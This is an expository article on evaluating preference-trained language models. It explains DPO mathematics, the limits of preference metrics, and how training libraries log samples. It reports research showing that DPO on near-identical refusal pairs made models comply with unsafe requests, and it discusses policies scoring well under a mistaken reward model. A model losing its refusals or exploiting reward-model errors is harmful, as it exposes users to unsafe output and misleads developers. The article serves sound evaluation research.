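# Reading model samples during the evaluation of preference-trained language models

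## Preference training, evaluation steps and the case for reading samples

Preference training comes late in a language model's development. By then the model has learned to predict text from a very large corpus and has usually gone through supervised fine-tuning, in which it learns to imitate good example answers. Each example in preference training pairs two answers to the same prompt and marks the one that people (or another model) liked better. Training then shifts the model toward answers like the preferred ones.

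Developers monitor a preference-training run through a few numbers. Many training programs can also have the model answer some prompts at regular intervals and save the answers for someone to read. Whether reading the answers adds anything depends on how the numbers are calculated, which takes a little mathematics to explain.

### Preference pairs

A preference pair is a prompt with two answers, one marked chosen and the other rejected. Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, the manual for an open-source training tool, gives a minimal example in which the prompt is "The sky is", the chosen answer is "blue" and the rejected answer is "green". Real pairs are longer, and the difference between the answers is seldom so clear. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) uses a set of 170,000 dialogues between a person and an automated assistant. Each dialogue ends with two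 machine-written answers and a label showing which one a human preferred.

Often no human labels the preference data. Lambert's *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, a chapter of his online book on training from human feedback, describes most of the popular datasets as synthetic, with a strong model rating other models' answers to decide which is chosen and which is rejected. For Olmo 3 and SmolLM3, two models released in 2025, the developers took the chosen answers from a fairly large model, Qwen 3 32B, and the rejected ones from a much smaller model in the same family, Qwen 3 0.6B. Either way, the answers in a preference dataset are finished texts, and often the model in training wrote none of them.

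### Two routes from pairs to a trained model

Researchers call the model being trained the "policy", a term from reinforcement learning, and write π(y | x) for the probability it assigns to an answer y given a prompt x. There are two main ways to fit a policy to preference pairs.

The older one begins with a reward model, a separate network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single score, r(x, y). The pairs contain verdicts and no scores, so something has to connect the two. The usual link is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952:

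P(y₁ beats y₂) = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give each answer an even chance of winning, and a lead of two points gives the higher-scoring answer a chance of about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model until its scores make the recorded verdicts as likely as possible.

Then comes reinforcement learning. The policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm changes the policy so as to maximise

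average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π_ref is the reference model, a frozen copy of the model from before preference training. The KL divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from that copy's, and β sets the strength of the penalty for moving. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only on text similar to its training data, and a policy trained without the penalty can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

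Direct preference optimization, or DPO, is the second route, and it rests on the fact that this maximisation problem has an exact solution. The best policy takes the reference model's probability for each answer, multiplies it by a factor that grows with the reward, and rescales:

π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × e^( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the rescaling constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. It is a sum over every possible answer, which makes it far too expensive to work with. But the equation can be turned around and solved for the reward:

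r(x, y) = β log [ π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ] + β log Z(x)

Now recall that the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. Both rewards contain the same β log Z(x), so the awkward term cancels. Write y_c for the chosen answer and y_r for the rejected one, and what remains is the DPO loss:

L = −average of log σ( β log [ π(y_c | x) / π_ref(y_c | x) ] − β log [ π(y_r | x) / π_ref(y_r | x) ] )

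The implicit reward of an answer is β log [ π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ]. It is positive if the policy gives the answer more probability than the reference model does, and negative if it gives less. The loss depends only on how far the chosen answer's implicit reward exceeds the rejected one's, and it falls as that margin grows.

Suppose, for example, that β is 0.1, the usual value in the experiments of Rafailov and colleagues, and that the log-probability of a chosen answer is −42 under the reference model and −40 under the policy. The difference is 2, so the implicit reward is 0.2. The rejected answer's log-probability falls from −45 to −50, so its implicit reward is −0.5. The chosen answer's reward is 0.7 higher, and the loss for this pair is about 0.40. When training starts from the reference model, both rewards are initially zero and the loss is about 0.69.

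Each training step pushes the probability of chosen answers up and that of rejected answers down, though only the gap between them enters the loss. The push is strongest on pairs that the implicit reward ranks in the wrong order.

DPO caught on because it is much simpler to run than the older RL-based method. Lambert's chapter traces its use from Zephyr-β in October 2023 through Llama 3 Instruct and Tülu 3, and *Lecture 6* of the accompanying course describes the loss as needing "no reward model, no sampling, no RL loop". The lack of sampling matters most here, because a DPO run can finish without the policy generating any text. In the older method, the policy has to generate text for training to continue, so samples exist whether or not anybody reads them.

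### What happens at an evaluation step

Before training begins, developers set some preference pairs aside. The program periodically pauses training to evaluate the model on these held-out pairs and logs the results to a dashboard. The README for a public copy of the direct preference optimization (DPO) reference code gives a default interval of 20,000 training examples.

NVIDIA's *Direct Preference Optimization in NeMo RL* explains how to track several held-out sets at once and how to name the metric, such as the loss on one of those sets, that the program uses when it saves versions of the model. That metric may therefore affect which version developers keep. Developers can also postpone some evaluations. Thinking Machines' *Evaluations* distinguishes inline evaluations, which run during training, from offline ones, which run on saved versions of the model.

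To score a held-out pair, the program uses teacher forcing. It joins the prompt to an existing answer and sends the whole text through the network. At each position, the network produces a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. The program takes the logarithm of the probability of the token that actually comes next and adds up these logarithms over the answer. One pass covers every position, as *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) describes for evaluations of this type, because the finished answer supplies all the earlier tokens in advance.

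If the chosen answer is "The capital of Germany is Berlin", the program scores "Berlin" by giving the policy the prompt and the words "The capital of Germany is", then recording the probability the policy assigns to "Berlin" as the next word. The policy might have gone wrong at the second word if it had generated the answer itself, but the score for "Berlin" would not show this, because each word is scored given the preceding words of the chosen answer. This method is called teacher forcing, after the image of a teacher who corrects each step of an exam before the pupil goes on to the next.

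Sampling works differently. The policy receives only the prompt. It produces one token, the program appends that token to the text, and the policy produces the next one from the prompt and everything it has written so far. An answer of 300 tokens takes 300 such steps, and a strange choice at step 5 is part of the input to all the steps after it. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) sets the two procedures side by side. If p is the prompt, r an existing answer and r̂ an answer that the model writes, then

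teacher forcing looks up P( rᵢ | p, r₁ … rᵢ₋₁ )

sampling draws r̂ᵢ from P( · | p, r̂₁ … r̂ᵢ₋₁ )

Both lines use the same network and prompt, but they differ in where the earlier tokens came from. This difference can matter a good deal. *Bridging the Training-Inference Gap in LLMs by Leveraging Self-Generated Tokens* (2024) warns that models trained only on existing text may behave inconsistently when they continue their own, especially after tokens they did not see in training. *Tight Sample Complexity of Transformers* (2026) makes the same distinction between training, which checks predictions on given text, and end-to-end evaluation, in which the model runs on its own output.

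Fixed texts also have a practical advantage. Neither the reference model nor the answers in the dataset change, so the model's scores for those answers can be computed once, in advance, which is impossible for text the policy has yet to write. The training code behind Ai2's *Direct Preference Optimization (DPO)* stores these scores and then removes the reference model from memory.

Here, a sample is a text that the policy generates in response to a prompt, and a sample log is the saved table of prompts, samples and training steps. The DPO reference code draws samples at each evaluation by default, though its README recommends switching this off for some multi-GPU set-ups, where sampling may be very slow. Hugging Face's *Callbacks* offers sample logging as an add-on.

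Rafailov and colleagues removed sampling from training, but their evidence for DPO comes largely from samples. In one experiment they did 22 training runs with several methods. Every 100 steps, they had the policy continue film reviews and scored the results with a sentiment classifier. In another experiment they had GPT-4 compare sampled summaries of forum posts with summaries written by people. DPO's summaries won about 61% of the comparisons, against 57% for the best setting of PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm.

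### The preference metrics

The usual dashboard shows four preference metrics. Reward accuracy is the share of preference pairs in which the chosen answer gets the higher reward. Reward margin is the average reward of chosen answers minus that of rejected ones. Preference loss is the training loss computed on held-out pairs. Hugging Face reports the fourth metric, average reward, separately for chosen and rejected answers; Ai2 also logs the average of the two.

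Suppose a held-out set has four pairs, and the chosen answer leads by 0.7, 0.1, −0.2 and 0.4. Reward accuracy is 75%, since three of the four leads are positive. The reward margin is 0.25, and the preference loss is about 0.59. Doubling every lead would double the margin but leave accuracy unchanged.

These definitions carry over to the older route with one change. Accuracy and margin there describe the reward model's performance on held-out pairs, but average reward usually means the reward model's mean score on answers the policy has just written.

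*AgenticGen* (2026), which describes a system for making video advertisements, reports the first metric. Its preference pairs record which of two outputs performed better commercially under controlled delivery. DPO raised accuracy from 49.72% to 56.48% for choosing an advertising strategy, and from 50.64% to 58.34% for writing the draft. The model was about as accurate as random guessing before DPO, and it still ranked more than 40% of pairs incorrectly afterward.

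The metrics also do not always move together. *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning* (Tang, 2026) compared 16 DPO configurations. Some produced models with higher margins but a negative average reward for chosen answers, and those models had lost existing abilities.

### The argument for reading samples

In DPO, every preference metric is computed from four log-probabilities per pair, one for each answer (chosen and rejected) under each model (policy and reference). Both answers existed before the evaluation began. This suggests that somebody should also read what the policy writes. The advice is more or less common sense, but it depends on five premises of quite different kinds.

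1. Preference metrics leave out the text the model writes. For DPO this is a claim about what enters the calculation. For the reinforcement-learning route it has to take another form, because there the reward model does score fresh text, and what goes missing is whatever a single score fails to convey. In both cases a further question is how much the omission matters, since a number can track the quality of a text without containing any of it.

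2. Samples drawn at evaluation resemble what the model will write in use. The prompts may differ, and so may the length limit, the instructions that precede the prompt and the temperature, a setting for how much randomness goes into the choice of each token. A person who reads short answers to held-out prompts learns about long conversations only as far as the one predicts the other.

3. A reader can recognise the failures that matter. Some need no expertise, such as an answer that repeats one sentence until it hits the length limit. Others look like good answers. The reader may also be another language model, in which case the premise is about that model's judgement.

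4. A sample small enough to read is large enough to contain those failures. A person will get through some dozens of answers at an evaluation step, perhaps, and a deployed model may write millions. This premise is about rates, and it can fail even if the reader is perfect.

5. The cost is worth paying. Generation takes machine time while training waits, and reading takes somebody's attention. The comparison has to include the alternatives, among them reading samples once, at the end of the run.

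The advice depends on all five premises, but how strong each premise must be depends on how strong the advice is. If the advice is only that somebody should glance at a few answers before a model is released, weak versions of the fourth and fifth premises are enough, because a few answers will contain any failure that appears in most answers, and checking them takes very little effort. A developer who wants to read samples at every evaluation step, and to stop a run because of what they contain, needs much stronger versions of both. The third premise also matters more in that case, because a false alarm would end a training run.

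## What preference metrics measure and what they leave out

Preference metrics for DPO almost by definition leave out the text a model writes, because they score existing answers. It is less clear how much this omission matters. If better scores on existing answers reliably went with better new answers, evaluators would not need to read the model's samples.

### The loss depends only on a difference

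Because the DPO loss sees only the gap between the two implicit rewards, it cannot register a change that both answers share. Subtract the same number k from both log-probabilities, and k cancels:

β [ (log π(y_c | x) − k) − log π_ref(y_c | x) ] − β [ (log π(y_r | x) − k) − log π_ref(y_r | x) ] = the same margin as before

A policy can make both answers in a preference pair 20 times less likely without changing the loss for that pair. Probabilities must add up to one, so the probability removed from these two answers must go to others, and the loss contains no term for those.

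Suppose a prompt has one chosen answer and one rejected answer, and all other possible texts together count as a third outcome. The table compares two policies that training with β = 0.1 might produce.

| | Reference model | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of chosen answer | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.792 |
| Probability of rejected answer | 0.40 | 0.0004 | 0.0079 |
| Probability of everything else | 0.20 | 0.9596 | 0.200 |
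| Implicit reward, chosen | 0 | −0.23 | 0.07 |
| Implicit reward, rejected | 0 | −0.69 | −0.39 |
| Reward margin | 0 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Preference loss | 0.693 | 0.489 | 0.489 |

Under policy A, the chosen answer has become ten times less likely and the rejected answer a thousand times less likely. The margin is 0.46, reward accuracy is 100%, and the loss has fallen from 0.693 to 0.489, but 96% of the policy's samples are other text that none of these metrics score. Policy B has the same margin, accuracy and loss, but writes the chosen answer 79% of the time.

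One of the usual metrics, the average reward of chosen answers, does distinguish the two policies. It is negative under A and positive under B, so a developer who watches it will know that the chosen answer has lost probability under A. The metric doesn't show where that probability went. Policy A is excellent if the 96% consists of good rewordings of the chosen answer, and useless if it consists of nonsense.

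The example is unrealistic because practically every sample from a real model, before training as well as after, is text that no metric has scored. Any particular answer of ordinary length is about as unlikely as the chosen answer in the previous section's illustration, which had a log-probability of −40, or a probability of about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸. The metrics can still be informative if texts that resemble the chosen answer gain and lose probability along with it, which has to be tested by experiment.

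In practice, the likelihoods of the two answers in a pair often move together. Thinking Machines' *DPO guide* shows an example run at step 50 with an average reward of 0.054 for chosen answers and 0.032 for rejected ones. Both are positive, so the policy had made the rejected answers more likely too. (The margin on the same dashboard is 0.002, about a tenth of the gap between those two rewards, perhaps because the code multiplies by β twice.) Later in a run, both likelihoods usually fall. Hugging Face's manual notes that DPO typically widens the margin by making rejected answers less likely, and seldom by making chosen ones more likely. For models that handle both images and text, *ACPO* (2026) reports a standard DPO run in which the chosen reward rose briefly and then declined to about +2, while the rejected reward fell to −25, so nearly all of the margin of 27 came from the rejected side.

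### Likelihood displacement

Preference training sometimes lowers the average log-probability of the chosen answers even as it lowers the preference loss. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement. They call it benign if the answers that gain probability are about as good as the chosen ones, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

Earlier researchers had blamed displacement on factors such as long answers, large datasets and limited model capacity. Razin and colleagues removed all of these. Each of their prompts contained a statement, and the model had to reply with a single token to show whether it agreed. They fine-tuned three small models on the preferred tokens, ran DPO on one randomly chosen prompt, and repeated this with ten prompts. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" over "Never", the probability of "No" fell from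 0.85 to a low of 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens whose probability rose most.

Their explanation starts from the fact that a language model stores a vector w for every token in its vocabulary. During training on a single-token pair, the log-probability of any other token z changes at a rate proportional to

w_z · (w_c − w_r)

plus a term that is the same for all tokens. Here w_c and w_r are the vectors of the chosen and rejected tokens. If those two tokens are similar, the subtraction removes most of what they have in common, and the remainder may point toward tokens that have little to do with the chosen one, or mean its opposite. With "No" and "Never", the shared part is presumably the negation.

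For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derived a similarity score from the model's internal representations of the two answers in a pair. They ranked pairs from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, by this score and ran DPO separately on groups of 512 pairs from different points in the ranking. In the groups with the least similar pairs, the chosen answers became more likely. As similarity increased, their probability rose less and then fell, without exception. Earlier work had proposed the number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other as a warning sign, but it did not predict these changes.

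Their largest experiment concerned safety training. They had Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct each write two answers to every unsafe prompt in the SORRY-Bench benchmark. A judge model labelled each answer as a refusal or a non-refusal. Refusals counted as preferred, and a reward model broke ties. Because both models already refused most unsafe requests, both answers were refusals for more than 70% of prompts, so most pairs taught the model to prefer one refusal over another.

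DPO reduced the loss on these pairs as intended, but the refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT. The drops were similar on prompts that Razin and colleagues had kept out of training. The data did not reward helpfulness, so a trade-off between safety and helpfulness cannot explain the result. After training, each model complied with some prompts that it had refused twice before training.

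This is the best single piece of evidence for the first premise because the training had a narrow purpose and produced the opposite result. A developer could have seen the chosen answers losing probability, but somebody had to let the model answer unsafe requests to learn that it now complied with them.

The experiment is also limited by its small models, which date from 2024, and by a dataset full of near-identical pairs. Razin and colleagues point out that DPO has worked well for general instruction-following, which suggests that displacement is often harmless there. They also found two ways to prevent the damage. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest similarity scores raised refusal rates, and adding a supervised term to the loss, which directly rewards the policy for giving chosen answers a high probability, kept the rates from falling.

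Displacement does not seem inevitable. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) recounts an argument from which some researchers concluded that DPO always lowers the likelihood of chosen answers. For answers drawn from the reference model, the average of log [ π / π_ref ] is −KL(π_ref ‖ π), which is never above zero, so on average the policy must make such answers less likely or leave their likelihood unchanged. But this average covers chosen and rejected answers together, so the chosen ones can become more likely if the likelihood of the rejected ones falls far enough, as it did in the groups of dissimilar pairs.

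Work from 2026 suggests that displacement persists once it occurs. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) tracked the probabilities of individual chosen answers over four passes through the data. Of the answers whose probability fell in the first pass, 99.63% kept falling in each of the next three. Displacement probably does the most harm where few answers are right. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) makes this point about mathematics and reasoning, where several groups had found that DPO lowers performance: a displaced proof has far fewer acceptable substitutes than a displaced refusal.

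### Ranking answers and writing them

Displacement shows how preference metrics could fail to reflect the quality of the text a model generates. Several groups have measured how often this happens by comparing how well a model ranks existing answers with the quality of the answers it writes.

*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) examines ranking accuracy in models that are now old. Ranking accuracy is the share of pairs in which the policy gives the chosen answer a higher probability than the rejected one. Reward accuracy instead compares how much each answer's log-probability has changed from the reference model's. Suppose the reference model gives a long chosen answer a log-probability of −60 and a short rejected answer −45, and training moves these to −59 and −47. With β = 0.1, the implicit rewards are +0.1 and −0.2, so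 reward accuracy counts the pair as correct. The policy is still e¹², or about 160,000, times as likely to write the rejected answer as the chosen one.

Chen and colleagues found ranking accuracies below 60% for a range of well-known preference-trained models. Zephyr-7B-DPO scored 42% on one dataset, or 54% after correcting for answer length, though a perfectly optimised model would have scored close to 100%. To explain this, they let c be the amount by which the reference model's log-probability for the rejected answer exceeds that for the chosen one, and showed that the policy ranks the pair correctly only once its loss on that pair is at or below −log σ(βc). In the example above c is 15, so with β = 0.1 the loss would have to fall from 0.69 to 0.20, but training had only brought it to 0.55. When they trained Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, fewer than 10% of the wrongly ranked pairs had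 switched to the right order by the time the held-out loss reached its minimum.

Ranking accuracy alone is weak evidence of how well a model writes, and Chen and colleagues do not recommend it as a measure of quality. So they had the Pythia model answer 500 prompts at various points in a DPO run, with GPT-4 judging the answers. Early in the run, ranking accuracy rose together with the win rate, the rate at which GPT-4 preferred the model's answers. Later, as the model's weights moved further from their starting point, ranking accuracy kept rising and test loss kept falling, but the win rate fell. A program that keeps the version with the lowest test loss would therefore have kept one that wrote worse than an earlier version.

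This result comes from one dataset, with GPT-4 as the judge, but it usefully qualifies the premise. The metrics were a decent guide to the text while the policy stayed near the reference model, and became a poor one as it moved away.

*Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) compares policies trained offline, on a fixed set of answer pairs, with policies trained online, on pairs the policy itself had just written. Both kinds of training used a loss closely related to DPO's. A preference model with 11 billion parameters stood in for human judgement throughout. It was used to label the original data and to measure how often each policy's answers beat those of a fixed opponent on 2,048 prompts.

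Tang and colleagues tested reward accuracy, the share of the dataset's pairs in which a policy picks the preferred answer, as it appears on a DPO dashboard. The offline policies reached 60–70%. The online policies stayed at or below 50%, about chance, yet they wrote better answers at the same distance from the reference model. Among the offline runs alone, reward accuracy correlated little with win rate. The metric can therefore mislead in both directions, and a developer who relied on it would have discarded the better models.

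Their policies had only 770 million parameters, so the pattern might be specific to small models from 2024. *ECHO* (Li, Javanmardi and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct recent test. Across 17 training runs on UltraFeedback, the better a run ranked held-out answers, the less often two public reward models scored its samples above those of the untrained base model. In other runs, on a dataset about driving, some models ranked unseen answers almost perfectly even though their output had collapsed.

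Li and colleagues also measured how little the loss responds to changes that affect both answers. Training shifted the model's internal state in much the same direction at every position in every text. They added only that shift to the base model and scored held-out answers again. In four runs, the shift lowered the log-probability of both chosen and rejected answers by 15 to 65 per token, but changed the average margin between them by at most 2.7. A drop of 15 makes a token about three million times less likely. The drop common to both answers is the cancelling k from the start of this section.

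The evidence against ranking metrics is consistent across losses and model generations, but the most dramatic cases come from methods more aggressive than ordinary DPO, the method most people use. Most of these runs used a loss that scores answers by their average log-probability per token and has no reference model. Ordinary DPO at its usual settings also built up a shared shift, but its text remained intact, even in runs three times as long as the standard one. Another limitation is that the 17-run comparison relies on reward models as judges.

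### Reinforcement learning: scores for the model's own text

The argument so far doesn't apply to reinforcement learning with a reward model, where the average reward is already a score for text the model generates. But that score doesn't account for the reward model's errors.

Developers usually check a reward model by its accuracy on held-out preference pairs, where most of the answers come from models other than the one being trained. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured how misleading this check can be. They used a strong public reward model as a stand-in for true human judgment and trained five weaker reward models to guide Pythia 2.8B. The five differed in their training pairs, which at one extreme all came from the policy about to be trained and at the other all came from UltraFeedback.

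The reward model trained only on UltraFeedback was right on 76% of UltraFeedback pairs but only 59% of pairs generated by the policy. The one trained on the policy's own answers was right on 63% of UltraFeedback pairs and 66% of the policy's pairs. A developer who chose between them by held-out accuracy on UltraFeedback would pick the one that is worse at judging the policy's answers. Reward models that did well on UltraFeedback but poorly on the policy's text also worked poorly for training policies.

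The gap can widen during a run because the policy keeps changing and the reward model does not. Tang and colleagues had seen this a year earlier, when they checked the smaller preference model that guided their online runs. Its accuracy on the policy's samples declined as those samples drifted away from its training data.

Accuracy, even when it is perfect, also shows only which answer scores higher, not by how much. Suppose a policy is equally likely to write three answers that deserve scores of 0, 0.5 and 1. A reward model that scores them 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52 ranks them all correctly, but the policy gains almost no reward by switching from the worst to the best. Razin and colleagues measure this with reward variance, the spread of scores over the answers a policy is likely to write. They prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount grows at least as fast as the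 variance to the power −1/3. If the variance is a thousand times smaller, the lower bound on training time is ten times larger.

To test this, Razin and colleagues compressed the true reward's scores without changing their order. The resulting reward model was 100% accurate but improved the policy much more slowly than the flawed ones did. After one pass through the data, the gain in true reward correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and at −0.51 with accuracy on UltraFeedback. The negative correlation is partly due to the compressed model, which they included on purpose, and they don't claim that accuracy is harmful. An average of variance and accuracy predicted the gain best, with a correlation of 0.94. Accuracy becomes more important in longer runs, because an inaccurate reward model can eventually lower the true reward.

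*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) also found, in an artificial setting, only a weak positive correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the quality of the policy it trains. Scores on *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, strongly predict how well a reward model does at a simpler task, best-of-N sampling, in which a program generates several answers and keeps the highest-scoring one. This fits the theory, since picking the best answer requires only ranking the answers correctly. For reinforcement learning, *RewardBench 2* finds that it also matters whether the policy and the reward model come from the same base model, which the reward model's accuracy alone cannot reflect.

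These findings do not all favour reading samples. If the reward model barely distinguishes between answers, the average reward will barely rise, and a developer can see that on the dashboard. When the average reward does rise, the developer needs samples to tell whether the answers have improved or the reward model is wrong about them. A reader's judgement is not fully independent of the reward model, however. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) observes that people usually judge a reward model by the answers its policy produces, and that the reward model also learned from human approval. People who read the samples may therefore make the same mistakes as the people who labelled the data.

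### Would better numbers do?

One objection to reading samples is that developers could instead log more metrics to catch what margins and accuracies miss. Common candidates are the log-probability of chosen answers, the entropy of the model's predictions, the length of its answers, and its distance from the reference model. All are useful, and most take little compute.

The log-probability of chosen answers, which Hugging Face's trainer already logs, shows the loss of probability in policy A, but it doesn't distinguish benign from catastrophic displacement. In the single-token experiments of Razin and colleagues, the size of the fall didn't indicate which kind had occurred. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" over "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, and the tokens that gained were mainly harmless variants such as "yes" without the capital. When they trained it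 to prefer "Sure" over "Yes", the probability of "Sure" fell less, from 0.98 to 0.39, but "No" and "Never" were among the tokens that gained.

The log-probability of the chosen answers is an unreliable guide to the quality of a model's text. In the experiments of Tang and colleagues, it fell in every run, including the online runs that produced the best text. Li and colleagues report a Gemma-2-9B run in which it rose slightly, by 0.62, although a single word and its variants dominated 11 of the 12 saved samples.

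Shi, Land and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested whether it is desirable to keep the chosen answers likely. They trained models with 7 and 35 billion parameters under three preference losses and many settings, then had a reward model compare the models' answers to 433 prompts with those of GPT-3.5-Turbo. A higher likelihood of chosen answers did not reliably bring a higher win rate, and very large margins between chosen and rejected answers sometimes went with a lower one. Models with a somewhat lower likelihood of chosen answers tended to write more varied text and to cope better with new prompts. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) reports a compatible result. A supervised term in its loss largely prevented the fall in chosen likelihood, but the trained model still lost ability on some tasks.

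Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. Shi and colleagues propose two warning signs based on entropy to watch for while the likelihood of chosen answers is falling. If entropy among the ten most likely tokens also starts to fall, some other token is probably taking over. If those ten tokens together lose probability, the output is becoming more random, and the model may begin to mix languages. Both signs preceded or accompanied declining performance in their runs, so entropy is a reasonable warning that text is becoming too narrow or too random. It does not measure content, so a model that confidently refuses a dangerous request can have the same entropy as one that confidently fulfils it. The entropy on Hugging Face's dashboard is calculated at positions in the dataset's answers, so it can look normal even when the model's own text is incoherent.

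Developers can use answer length to detect empty answers and answers that run on to the limit. Length does not distinguish a thorough answer from a padded one, or a short correct answer from a short refusal. Developers also cannot infer length from the other metrics. Shi and colleagues found no obvious relation between the length of a model's answers and the likelihood of the chosen ones. Measuring length requires generating answers, so developers who log it already have samples.

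Distance from the reference model, usually measured as KL divergence, is the best candidate for a general warning sign. In the three-outcome example, it is 1.41 for policy A and 0.51 for policy B, even though the two policies have the same margin, accuracy and loss. Using distance this way also fits the finding that how well a policy ranks responses and how well it writes them diverge as it moves away from the reference model. Tang and colleagues saw performance rise and then fall with growing distance on all four of their datasets. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same kind of decline for DPO and two related losses, in models of 1 to 6.9 billion parameters.

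A threshold is hard to set because the turning point depended on the method in both studies, and also on the dataset in Tang and colleagues' study. A distance of 1.41 is equally consistent with a policy that has learned to reword the chosen answer and one that has learned to write nonsense. Estimating the distance also requires samples. Tang and colleagues drew one answer to each of 256 prompts and compared its probability under the two models. Saving these answers after they are generated takes almost no extra work.

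Metrics built to detect a particular failure are the strongest argument against reading samples. Li and colleagues track how much of the probability that a policy takes away from rejected answers ends up on a single token, which can reveal a coming collapse before the model has generated any text. For that failure, the metric would give better warning than a person reading samples every few thousand steps, but they could build it only because they already knew what kind of failure to look for. The refusal rate in the SORRY-Bench experiment is more informative than any margin, but a program can calculate it only from answers the model has written, and only after somebody has thought to count refusals.

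## How samples are drawn and logged during evaluation

A refusal rate, like any number about a model's own answers, is computed from text that the model writes. That text depends on the policy, the prompt, the formatting around the prompt, the rule for choosing tokens and the point at which generation stops. So the second premise, that samples resemble what the model will write in use, depends partly on settings that developers control.

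### The procedure

A basic version fits in a few lines of pseudocode:

```
prompts  = a list chosen before training
settings = temperature, length limit, answers per prompt

before training, for each prompt:
    ref_text[prompt] = generate(reference model, template(prompt), settings)

at each evaluation step, for each prompt:
    text, stop_reason = generate(policy, template(prompt), settings)
    save step, prompt, text, ref_text[prompt],
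         reward(prompt, text), length(text), stop_reason
```

The chat template turns a conversation into a single text for the model to read, with markers showing whose turn it is and where each turn begins and ends. Generation ends when the model writes an end marker or reaches the length limit, and the stop reason records which happened.

The reference model is frozen, so it has to answer a fixed list of prompts only once. Its answers serve as a control. If it answers a prompt well and the policy answers the same prompt badly under the same settings, preference training is the likely cause. If both answer badly, the cause may be the settings or a weakness the model had before preference training.

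A sample without a control is hard to interpret. In an older version of its DPO manual, Hugging Face told developers that a rising reward margin means the model is generating better responses. Just below, it printed an answer from a model trained this way, which starts the same sentence about Hugging Face three times. DPO could have caused the repetition, but the starting model had only 0.5 billion parameters, and small models often repeat themselves anyway. The example includes neither the decoding settings nor the starting model's answer to the same question, so a reader can't tell. (The current version has dropped both the claim and the sample.)

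The control works only if the reference model stays fixed. Hugging Face's trainer has an option, off by default, that moves the reference model toward the policy every 512 steps by replacing its weights with a mixture of 60% policy and 40% old reference model. A program that generates new answers from this moving model at each evaluation compares the policy with a recent version of itself, so slow deterioration may not show. Using answers saved before training avoids this problem.

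The reward column also needs care. In a DPO run, a program might log the implicit reward of each sample. Averaged over answers that the policy itself writes, with its probabilities unadjusted, this equals

β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

which is never negative and grows as the policy moves away from the reference model. It would grow even if the policy were learning to write nonsense, because the policy would give that nonsense more probability than the reference model does. The implicit reward of samples therefore measures drift. To measure quality, the program needs a scorer from outside the training, such as a separate reward model.

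### How training libraries log samples

At its default interval, the original DPO code draws about eight sets of samples in one pass over the 170,000 dialogues used in the original experiments. But every complete training command in the code's instructions turns sampling off, so a developer who copies one gets only the metrics.

Defaults matter even more in TRL, Hugging Face's open-source training library, which has about 3 million downloads a month according to Hugging Face's *TRL v1.0* (2026). Its DPO settings used to include a generate_during_eval flag, which was off by default. When a developer turned it on, both the policy and the reference model generated answers during evaluation, and the program sent them to Weights & Biases or Comet, which store and chart training results.

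Hugging Face then deprecated the flag, scheduled its removal for version 0.29.0 and told users to switch to a callback, an add-on that the trainer runs at set moments. The DPO settings page of August 2026 no longer lists the flag. It is also absent from the settings in Hugging Face's *KTO Trainer*, the manual for a related method that learns from single answers labelled good or bad. The planned removal fits Hugging Face's decision to spread incompatible changes over the library's releases before version 1.0, which came out on March 31, 2026.

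Two callbacks now generate and log samples during evaluation, according to Hugging Face's documentation. LogCompletionsCallback lets the developer set the decoding options, the number of prompts and the interval. By default it generates an answer to every prompt in the evaluation set, at the same interval as evaluation, and sends the answers to Weights & Biases or Comet. A held-out set of 2,000 prompts therefore produces 2,000 answers each time, far more than anybody will read. WeaveCallback also covers the whole evaluation set by default. It runs whenever the trainer evaluates and sends its results to Weave, another Weights & Biases product. It saves the answers and, if the developer supplies scorers (functions that take a prompt and an answer and return a number), adds the scores and a summary.

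The callbacks offer more control than an on/off flag, but their descriptions do not mention answers from the reference model, which the flag provided. With WeaveCallback, the trainer's eval_on_start setting should make up for this by running an evaluation before the first training step. The policy is normally still identical to the reference model then, so its first answers can be used for comparison.

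A developer has to set all of this up. By default, Hugging Face's DPO trainer runs no evaluations and reports to no tracking service.

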